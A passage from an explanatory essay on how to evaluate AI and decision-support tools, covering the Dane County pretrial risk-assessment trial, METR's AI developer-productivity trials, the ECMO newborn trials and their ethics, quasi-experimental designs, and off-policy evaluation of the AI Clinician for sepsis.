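Showing the judge the PSA had no statistically significant effect on missed risks, unnecessary bail or total mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the study could still have missed a useful improvement. A rough calculation from the published totals, without statistical adjustment, gives a margin of error of plus or minus about seven percentage points for the share of decisions that were mistakes. The researchers also looked for a rule that would show the judge the PSA only where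 it helped. The best rule showed it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and reduced mistakes by about one percentage point.

The tool alone would have been harsher than the judge, since it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases. When the outcome was a new crime, the tool would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail, but it was unclear whether it would have missed more or fewer risks. The judge alone was better than the tool alone if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed risk. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any weight tested, from 0.01 to 100. Among non-white defendants, the tool would also have made more mistakes in total, although it doesn't use race. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool would also have made more mistakes overall when the outcome was violent crime.

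The method works for any system that researchers can run on the old cases, so they also tried Llama 3, an open language model. They gave it the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too would have caused more unnecessary bail than the judge in every subgroup, and most comparisons showed no clear difference in missed risks. Llama 3 is far behind today's best models and, unlike the judge, had not heard the lawyers argue, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model with the full file would do.

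Old records also make it hard to show that a system is much better than the judge. If the system would have set bail for someone the judge released, that person's later behaviour shows whether it was right, but the records offer no such check when it would have released someone for whom the judge set bail. Suppose 200 of the 250 people given bail in the invented example would have stayed out of trouble if released. A perfect system would avoid all 150 missed risks and all 200 cases of unnecessary bail. But an analyst with only that group's records would have to allow that all 200 might have offended, and would conclude that the system makes somewhere between 350 fewer mistakes than the judge and 50 more.

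Randomizing whether judges see the perfect system's advice would give a single estimate, but that estimate could show no benefit if judges overrode the advice whenever they couldn't understand the reasons for it.

### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the full trial after a two-year follow-up. The advice again moved decisions towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for instance, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't detectably change either.

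Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. If the 1,891 interim cases were about 40% of the total, the trial had about 4,700 cases. Reliably detecting a fall in new offences from 27% to 25% would take about 7,500 cases in each group. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small benefit or a small harm remains possible.

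They offer two explanations as best guesses. One is that the tool was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

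Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the county would supply the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

### Changing the rule only where it is safe

If the tool is poor, the trial's data would be hard to use to improve it, because the trial randomized whether the judge saw a recommendation but not what the tool recommended. The tool always gives the same recommendation to people with the same scores, so the records contain no cases in which it recommended something different for them. Most methods for estimating how a new rule would perform need such variation, which researchers call overlap.

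Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) get around this with a method called safe policy learning. They assume a limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar people, calculate the worst result a new recommendation could produce, and change the rule only if that result is at least as good as the existing rule's.

Suppose a rule gives a treatment only to people who score 5 or more, and 80% of those who score exactly 5 do well. Assume that the success rate with treatment changes by at most two percentage points for each step in the score. Then at least 78% of people who score 4 would do well with treatment. If only 75% of them do well without it, extending the treatment to them is safe. For people who score 2, the guaranteed minimum is 74%. If 75% of them do well without treatment, the rule continues to withhold it, even though it might have helped them.

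Because of this caution, the safe rule can miss some of the possible improvement. In one of the paper's simulations, treatment helps everyone, but the existing rule gives it only to people with higher scores. The safe rule extends treatment to some of the others and improves the average result by 2.5%, whereas treating everyone would have improved it by 4.2%.

In Dane County, the method could improve the violence flag only if the harm of a new violent crime is set low enough relative to the harm of flagging someone. In that case, the data support classifying some people as lower risk. Otherwise, the method keeps the existing flag. It could not improve the bail recommendation at all because the data were too noisy. Judges decide for themselves after seeing the recommendation, which makes it harder to work out what a different one would have led to.

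The guarantee also holds only if the assumed limit on how much outcomes can differ is correct, which the data cannot fully test. A superhuman adviser would often recommend things that nobody had tried on similar people. The worst possible result would then usually look bad, so the method would keep the old rule.

### Whether bail prevents anything

So far, setting bail has counted as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond. But some people would also offend after paying bail, so bail would not prevent the offense. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates people into four groups. "Safe" people would not offend under either decision, and "hopeless" people would offend under both. In "preventable" cases the person would offend only without bail, and in "backlash" cases only with it.

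If Danser and colleagues are right that only about 5% of people in Dane County are in the preventable group, most of the bail that counted as correct probably prevented no crime. Recommending bail for more people could have reduced the share who offended by at most about five percentage points, even if the adviser had known exactly how everyone would behave. Such an adviser could have done much more good by identifying people who didn't need bail, but that would barely have changed the figures for new crime.

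Taking both possible outcomes into account requires assuming that no confounder is missing from the records, which the Dane County analysis did not have to assume. Imai and colleagues could defend this assumption in a sister trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, because the judges there decided from paper files without a hearing. The researchers obtained those files, including the police officers' written accounts of the arrests.

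The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool. Without its advice, they set cash bail when the tool would have recommended release in 53% of all cases. With its advice, the figure was 46%. In Dane County the tool was harsher than the judge, so results from one court are a poor guide to the same tool's effect in another.

Whether the advice improved decisions depended on how much harm Imai and colleagues assumed bail does. The greater the assumed harm, the more often decisions made with the PSA were judged better. The trial can't measure that harm, because a person who spends two weeks in jail may lose a job or a home, which a record of rearrests doesn't show. People in jail also can't be rearrested for crimes outside it, so a court that jailed everyone before trial would look very successful if new crime were the only outcome counted.

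## Practical and ethical limits on randomization

When researchers randomize advice, as they did in Dane County, some people have to decide without it. Those who have come to rely on the advice may refuse, and researchers may think it wrong to ask them if the advice is likely to save lives. Refusals badly damaged a recent trial of AI coding tools. The ethical problem was especially serious in 1980s trials of a machine that kept newborn babies alive.

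### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, has run two trials on whether AI helps experienced programmers work faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report on the first. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. The effect of allowing AI was

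S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

with an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (S = +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The slowdown is weak evidence about current AI, because the early 2025 tools were far weaker than today's and the developers knew their projects unusually well. The gap between belief and measurement is more worrying, because it means that people who use an AI every day can be wrong about whether it helps them.

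METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It collected data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

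The later estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, though both intervals include zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

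Those who did take part chose which tasks to submit. When METR (2026) surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose AI reduces the time a developer needs by 10% on half of their tasks and by 50% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 30%. If the developer submits only tasks of the first kind to the trial, the result will be a saving of about 10%, and a larger trial would only estimate that 10% saving more precisely. The comparison is fair for the tasks in the trial, but AI saves the least time on those tasks.

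The real bias may be much smaller than in this example, because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers, and each may have withheld only a few tasks. If one task in ten had the 50% saving and developers withheld all of those tasks, the trial would estimate a 10% saving when the true saving was 14%. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, but the missing people are probably the heaviest users of AI, the group METR most wants to study.

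Some developers also abandoned tasks after the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. This can bias the result more, because the tasks finished with and without AI are then different. Suppose AI has no effect, and half the tasks take two hours and half take six. With AI allowed, developers finish everything and average four hours. Without it, they give up on half of the long tasks, and the tasks they finish average three hours and 20 minutes. AI now seems to make tasks take 20% longer. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would correct this only if they had foreseen which tasks would be long.

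### METR's other options

METR listed several ways to continue, and has since tried some of them. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which should reduce refusals but would cost more and cover only a short period of work. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing and can't withhold particular tasks. But the prospect of weeks without AI would drive away even more of the keenest AI users, and the trial would compare 57 developers instead of 800 tasks.

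Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

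Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing. But the result measures only how much better one model is than another, on a single task that METR chose. Researchers could repeat this with each new model and multiply the speed-ups, if they assumed that speed-ups on one task carry over to others. Even then, the combined figure would show the speed-up over unaided work only if someone had compared the first model with no AI.

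METR (2026) also tried a method without a comparison group, surveying 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people use AI to build things, such as a dashboard for their data, that would have taken a long time by hand but aren't worth much. METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

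METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The counterfactual is the language model's guess, which METR checked against 34 human guesses. The transcripts also leave out whatever people did without AI and include work they would otherwise have skipped. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit.

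Epoch AI, another research group, had the same problem when it studied 41 contributors to a software repository. The share of working days that it rated at 24 hours of effort or more rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this suggests a benefit from AI but isn't causal evidence, because it doesn't know how long the work would have taken without AI.

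METR's remaining option is to test what AI agents can do alone, which avoids the problem of recruiting participants but doesn't measure how much the agents help people who use them.

As AI tools improved and developers came to expect more from them, fewer developers were willing to work without AI. Trials are therefore easiest to run before people depend on a tool, but the version available then may be much worse than the one they eventually use.

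### A heart-lung machine for newborns

In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine does the work of the lungs by draining blood from a vein, adding oxygen and returning the blood to the body. By 1985, several hospitals had reported that at least 80% of newborns with severe lung failure survived on ECMO. Doctors believed that at least 80% of such babies would have died on conventional treatment, but none of the reports had a comparison group from the same period. An earlier trial of ECMO in adults had not found that it improved survival.

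A team at the University of Michigan felt obliged to run a randomized trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) but was reluctant to deny half the babies a treatment that might save their lives. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes their compromise, called "randomized play-the-winner". It works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. To assign a baby, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment. Later babies are therefore more likely to get whichever treatment has been doing better.

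The first baby got ECMO and survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second got conventional treatment and died, which made it three to one. The next eight babies all drew ECMO and survived. This run of draws was not very unlikely, because each survival added another ECMO ball. The chance of drawing ECMO rose from 3/4 to 4/5 and eventually to 10/11, and the product of the eight chances is 3/11, or 27%. The trial then stopped randomizing, as planned, and two more babies received ECMO and survived.

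Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved ECMO improved survival. Many others were unconvinced, because only one baby had received conventional treatment. Even if 60% of such babies survived on conventional treatment, a single baby would have a 40% chance of dying. That baby was also the sickest in the study, according to *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989). Another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its babies survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three balls of each kind, which would probably have put more babies in the comparison group.

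Ware, a statistician at Harvard, helped to run a second trial at two Boston hospitals. Of 13 babies with equally severe disease at those hospitals in 1982 and 1983, 11 had died. In the new trial, doctors would assign babies to ECMO or conventional treatment in equal numbers until four had died on either one, and then give everyone the other. They reached that point after 19 babies. All nine on ECMO had survived, compared with six of the ten on conventional treatment. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, of whom 19 survived.

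Based on the old records, about 15% of these babies would have been expected to survive without ECMO, but 60% did. Compared with those records, ECMO would have seemed to save 85 of every 100 babies, while the randomized comparison suggests about 40. The groups were tiny, so chance could explain the difference. The records may also have been misleading, since the team had searched them for a group with high mortality.

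When randomization stopped, the evidence fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.054), but Ware found it hard to defend continuing. He calculated that, even ignoring all the earlier evidence, there was only about a 1% chance that ECMO was the worse treatment. In a published comment on Ware's paper, the statistician Donald Berry went further. He argued that the Michigan results and older records were already strong enough evidence to make it unethical to give any baby in the Boston trial conventional treatment.

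A much larger British trial followed in the 1990s. Of 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care, and the organizers stopped recruiting early because ECMO was clearly better. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant* (Elbourne et al., 2002) combined all four randomized trials and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56% (95% confidence interval 39 to 69%). ECMO has since become standard practice for severe heart and lung failure at all ages, according to *The Story of ECMO*, which describes the Michigan trial as the critical one.

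Berry was right that ECMO saved lives. But nearly a third of the British babies assigned to it died, whereas almost none had in the American trials, so the early results were a poor guide to how well it would work elsewhere. The British trial was also the only one of the four to report disability at one year, which matters because ECMO can cause bleeding in the brain. The human toll of getting this evidence was high, since 24 more babies died in the conventional group than in the ECMO group.

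### Equipoise and consent

Doctors have a duty not to give a patient a treatment they believe is worse. The usual justification for randomizing patients anyway is equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. Few trials would last long if each doctor had to be uncertain, because doctors form opinions as results come in. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that disagreement among experts is enough. On that view, Berry's confidence in ECMO did not make the Boston trial unethical, because many informed doctors still had doubts.

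Freedman's standard can permit a trial that its investigators find very hard to continue. Some statisticians told Ware that he should have kept randomizing until the difference was statistically significant. He replied that this was unsatisfactory when the next baby's survival might depend on which treatment it got.

Both American teams also departed from normal consent practice by randomizing the babies first and then asking permission only from the parents of those assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare parents from choosing between confusing options and later blaming themselves. But the parents of babies on conventional treatment did not know about the study, and Ware acknowledged that withholding this information raised difficult questions.

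*Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found that most members of the public surveyed considered it acceptable to ask for consent after randomization. The treatment in its scenarios was a common food supplement, so respondents might feel differently about treatment for a dying baby. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found that patients were less willing to join a hypothetical trial when its description disclosed equipoise, stating that nobody knew which treatment was better. Yet the trial would be hard to justify without that uncertainty.

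### People who object to the comparison itself

Some people seem to dislike experiments even when they would accept either treatment. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that the director put them on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average ratings were 3.9 for the badges, 4.4 for the posters and 2.7 for the experiment.

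None of the stories mentioned asking patients for consent. In the four studies whose comments Meyer and colleagues analysed, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about the lack of consent, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read that everyone would get the same thing. Others thought experts should already know what works. Healthcare workers objected about as much as the public did.

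Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn argued in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that a statistical problem had produced much of this effect. Suppose 20% of people dislike the badges and a different 20% dislike the posters. An experiment that includes both policies then upsets 40% of people, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less; the exception was a scenario about the design of autonomous vehicles. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. Although 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three choices, 37% ranked it as the best.

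Later work casts doubt on how general the effect is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Nina Mazar and two colleagues reproduced the effect when they copied one of the original studies exactly, but found no general aversion in six studies with different wording, more countries and more ways to respond. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact copy had worked perfectly and that the other six had changed many things at once. It seems safe to say that a minority of people object to some experiments for this reason, and that how an experiment is described makes a big difference.

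Officials may avoid a trial even when one is possible. Norwegian government agencies found it easier to launch an unproven programme everywhere than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it, according to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*. Politicians wanted to show that they could act, and worried that the public would not accept randomization.

### Advice believed to be superhuman

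If a hospital believes that an AI system gives better advice than any doctor, a trial may look like the ECMO trials, with patients in the comparison group dying without something the hospital could have given them. The fairness of that comparison depends on the evidence for the hospital's belief. Early ECMO enthusiasts were right that the treatment worked but probably overestimated its benefit, and the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up. A trial is therefore not unethical just because uncontrolled results are impressive or the system's users are confident in it.

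Freedman's standard is hard to apply here because it relies on the opinions of experts who cannot check the advice. They may well disagree, which would permit a trial, but their disagreement would reflect how little they know about the system. One strong randomized trial would be a much better reason to stop withholding the advice than a consensus among doctors who can't check it.

A small benefit also complicates the duty not to withhold a better option. Each patient in the comparison group faces less added risk, but the trial needs so many patients that more of them die in total. The sepsis system from earlier, which would lower deaths from 17.5% to 16.5%, would need about 22,000 patients in each group. If it works, about 220 more people would die in the comparison group than in the group with advice. A system that lowered deaths from 25% to 17.5% would need only about 460 patients per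 group, with about 35 extra deaths. But if hospitals treat a million such patients a year, wrongly rejecting the first system would lead to 10,000 more deaths a year, as would adopting one that was a percentage point worse than doctors.

An urn like Michigan's could reduce the number of people who go without good advice. It needs outcomes that arrive quickly, such as deaths from sepsis rather than interval cancers, and it would have to start with many more balls so that a few early deaths couldn't determine the later assignments.

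Once a trial has shown that a system works, the comparison group for its successor can receive the older version, much as METR's participants received Opus 4.6. This avoids withholding proven advice from anyone, but the two versions may differ so little that only a very large trial could detect the difference.

In medicine, recent proposals favour more trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues' staged plan from 2026, for instance, leaves the larger trial until after clearance, which makes sense for safety. But by then doctors may be as unwilling to give up the device as METR's developers were to give up their tools. Dane County dropped its comparison group before it had its final results. Randomizing hospitals as they first receive the device would reduce the risk of losing the comparison group.

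### When a failure would be catastrophic

The ethical worry with ECMO was that some babies went without the new treatment. When the failure of advice could be catastrophic, as with advice on running a national power grid, the worry is about the people who get it, because a trial reveals a dangerous flaw by letting it do harm. Ware's rule of stopping after four deaths limited the harm to a few babies, but no such rule helps if even one failure is unacceptable.

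Rare failures may not show up in a trial. If a system fails catastrophically once in 10,000 decisions on average, there is a 37% chance that a trial of 10,000 decisions will contain no failure. The system would probably look excellent in such a trial, because its advice was better on all the ordinary days. And if a blackout spreads from the regions using the system to those that aren't, the comparison group suffers too, and the trial understates the damage.

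Equipoise is a poor guide to whether a system should be tried on a whole country. Experts might be evenly divided over whether the system is better on average, and the trial could still be reckless. Researchers can randomize smaller, reversible decisions, such as how to schedule repairs on local power lines. Success in those trials would be some evidence that the system's advice is good, but very little evidence about how it behaves in an emergency that the small decisions never produce.

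### Partial substitutes for a full trial

When nobody will accept a permanent comparison group, a staggered rollout may be possible. Some hospitals get the AI tool this year and all the others get it next year, serving as the comparison group until then. If the order is random, this is still a randomized trial. A staggered rollout can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the gap between the first hospital and the last.

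If the hospitals choose when to adopt the tool, researchers can compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the death rate falls from 10% to 8% at a hospital that adopts the tool, and from 9% to 8.5% at one that hasn't yet. The estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 percentage points, the difference between the two changes. This assumes that without the tool, the first hospital's death rate would also have fallen by half a point. The assumption fails if the hospital bought the tool as part of a wider effort to improve and hired more nurses in the same month.

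Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this method on 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity more than they increased the companies' software output. For AI agents, this was because the code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. METR's trials timed individual tasks, so they would not have detected such a backlog across a company. However, the companies chose when to adopt the tools, so the result depends on early and late adopters having been on similar paths.

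Another approach leaves everyone free to use the tool but randomly encourages some people to use it, for example with training or reminders. Suppose 60% of encouraged doctors use it and 40% of the others do, and that 9.6% of the first group's patients die compared with 10.0% of the second's. If encouragement affects patients only by changing whether doctors use the tool, the difference of 0.4 percentage points comes from the extra 20% of doctors who use it because they were encouraged. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives a reduction in deaths of two percentage points among their patients.

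The method assumes that the training doesn't improve care in any other way, and that nobody stops using the tool because of the encouragement. Since only a fifth of doctors change their behaviour, it also needs about 25 times as many patients as a trial in which everyone follows their assignment. It doesn't force anyone to work without AI, but it wouldn't have solved METR's problem. The developers METR was missing would use AI with or without a reminder, and the method can't measure AI's effect on people whose behaviour the encouragement doesn't change.

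A score cutoff can be used to estimate a warning's effect without randomization. In the Taiwanese trial of heart recordings, the system issued a warning when a patient's score passed the 95th percentile. A hospital that gave such warnings to every doctor could compare patients just above the cutoff with patients just below it, who would be almost equally ill. If 12% of those just below died and 9% of those just above, the warning probably prevented about three deaths per hundred patients near the cutoff. This design is attractive when the duty to help is strongest, because nobody has to withhold warnings about the sickest patients.

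The comparison depends on nothing else changing at the cutoff. If the same score also moves a patient to intensive care, the comparison can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the move. A nurse who repeats a test to push a worrying patient over the cutoff also makes the two groups different. The scores must be fine enough that patients just above and below the cutoff are alike, which is doubtful for Dane County's six-point scale. The result applies only to patients near the cutoff. Those with the highest scores may benefit much more from a warning, or be too ill for it to help, but they all get one, so there is no unwarned group to compare them with.

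## Estimating the value of an AI's sepsis treatments from hospital records

Even where nobody can randomize treatment, a hospital usually has years of records showing what its doctors did and what happened to their patients. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues at Imperial College London and elsewhere used such records to build the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, then used more records to estimate how well it would do. Although the system had never treated a patient, they concluded in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that its choices were on average reliably better than those of human clinicians.

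The estimate of the value of the AI's treatments was an off-policy evaluation, because the records came from doctors' choices and not the AI's. Studies using records estimated the effects of Facebook advertisements poorly and the effects of drugs better, but those studies mostly concerned one choice per person. Treating sepsis takes a series of choices, each of which depends on how the patient responded to the last.

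### How the AI Clinician learned

Doctors treating sepsis must repeatedly decide how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions by similarity into 750 groups, called states.

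At each step the system could choose no fluid or one of four dose ranges, and likewise for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions. It received a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The researchers counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. These counts amount to a simulated intensive care unit, in which an algorithm can work out the value of an action:

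Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s′) is any reward received there, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there. The 0.99 makes a reward worth 1% less for each step of delay. The algorithm started with a random policy, calculated these values, switched each state to its most valuable action, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing. This is a form of reinforcement learning, where a system learns what actions lead to the most reward in the long run.

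Komorowski and colleagues then scored the resulting policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI's. The AI tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under the AI's policy.

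The score of 84.5 is suspiciously high. Even without the discount for delay, it implies that only about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The AI would therefore have to prevent at least about half of the deaths. Komorowski and colleagues themselves point out that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a later study of how clinicians respond to the system, cites a similarly large potential reduction in mortality, from around 13% to around 5%.

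### Reweighting old records

To estimate the value of a new policy, analysts give more weight to records in which doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. They calculate the right weight for each record from its probability.

Under any policy π, the probability of a particular record is a product of two kinds of terms. One is π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The other is the probability that the patient then moves to the next state. A patient's response to a dose doesn't depend on who chose it, so when we divide the record's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, the response terms cancel. What remains is

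w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Importance sampling estimates the average outcome under the new policy by averaging w × R over the old records, where R is the outcome of a record.

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients. Of those 20, 16 survived, as did 56 of the other 80. A new policy would give the drug to 60% of such patients. Each treated patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each untreated patient 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is (3 × 16 + 0.5 × 56)/100, or 76%.

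In this example the weights add up to the number of patients. In real data they often don't, and the estimate can then be absurd. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used a similar set of sepsis records and got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's creators used, prevents this by dividing by the total weight:

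V = (sum of w × R) / (sum of w)

The estimate always lies within the range of outcomes in the data, which can make it look more trustworthy than it is. If only one record has any weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

The effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate, so a low value is a useful warning sign. In the example, the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 200, so the 100 records give about the same precision as 50 equally weighted ones.

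The formula also needs π_old, the probability that the doctors would have chosen each dose. Doctors don't record this probability, so analysts have to estimate it, which is the subject of *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018). Small errors multiply across steps, so if the estimated probability is 10% too low at each of ten steps, the record's weight will be nearly three times its correct value.

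Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, it averages

m_new(s) + w × (R − m(s, a))

over the records, where m_new(s) is the outcome the model predicts under the new policy and m(s, a) is its prediction for the action the doctor took. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of patients would survive on a drug, but only 80% of those who got it did. For a policy of treating everyone, the second term averages −10 points and corrects the estimate to 80%. With enough data, the method works if either the model or the estimate of π_old is right.

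Doubly robust estimation can't work well when hardly any records are available to correct the model. Gottesman and colleagues' model gave their learned policy a value of about 70, although even a policy under which nobody died would have scored only about 50, given typical lengths of stay and a steeper discount for delay. Their doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors', but the apparent advantage disappeared when they used weighted importance sampling without the model.

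### Why so few records count

The AI Clinician recommends one action in each state, so a record gets a weight of zero as soon as the doctor does something else. If a doctor and an AI agree half the time at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps, they agree at all ten in one record out of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. About 17 of the Boston hospital's 17,083 admissions would then be usable.

| Agreement at each step | Records usable after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
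|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Real agreement comes in runs because a stable patient may need the same treatment for hours. The losses are therefore less extreme than this, but still severe. Of the 3,855 patients Gottesman and colleagues set aside for testing, an average of only 25 had any weight under the learned policy. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment in each state left only 167.

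Komorowski and colleagues avoided giving any record zero weight by assuming that the AI would take its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action the remaining 1%. But if the 1% is split equally among the other 24 actions, a single disagreement between the clinician and the AI makes a record count about 2,400 times less, other things being equal, so the assumption recovers very little of the lost information.

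More records help only if doctors sometimes do what the AI recommends, and they do so least often where the AI departs most from ordinary practice. If an AI agrees with doctors 95% of the time, many records are usable, but most of them only help us estimate the results of what doctors already do. Any improvement has to come from the other 5% of decisions. If a superhuman system recommends a treatment that no doctor has tried on that kind of patient, π_old is zero and the weight is undefined, no matter how many more records of the same kind we collect.

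Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to evaluate only policies fairly close to what doctors already do. They hope AI can help clinicians match the best doctors at their best moments, but don't expect it to discover a wonderful, untried treatment by analyzing records. The AI Clinician's creators mostly followed this advice by excluding treatments that doctors rarely used. This makes the system safer and easier to evaluate, but limits it to choosing better among familiar treatments.

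The sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested lost its estimated advantage over doctors in some complex cases. Across 6,928 patients, the value of the AI's policy, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The difference was −2.98 points (−6.24 to 1.38) among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, and −1.43 points (−4.21 to 1.83) where the plausible treatments differed widely. Severity alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the AI kept most of its estimated advantage among patients with high organ-failure scores.

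The estimates for complex cases suggest that the AI did worse than doctors, but they are too imprecise to establish this. The expert panel's low ratings of the AI's advice support the same conclusion. The estimates and the ratings have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone.

### Why withholding treatment can look best

In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with the highest estimated value was never to give sepsis patients fluids or vasopressors. Only patients who received neither counted toward that estimate, and doctors mostly leave people untreated when they aren't very ill.

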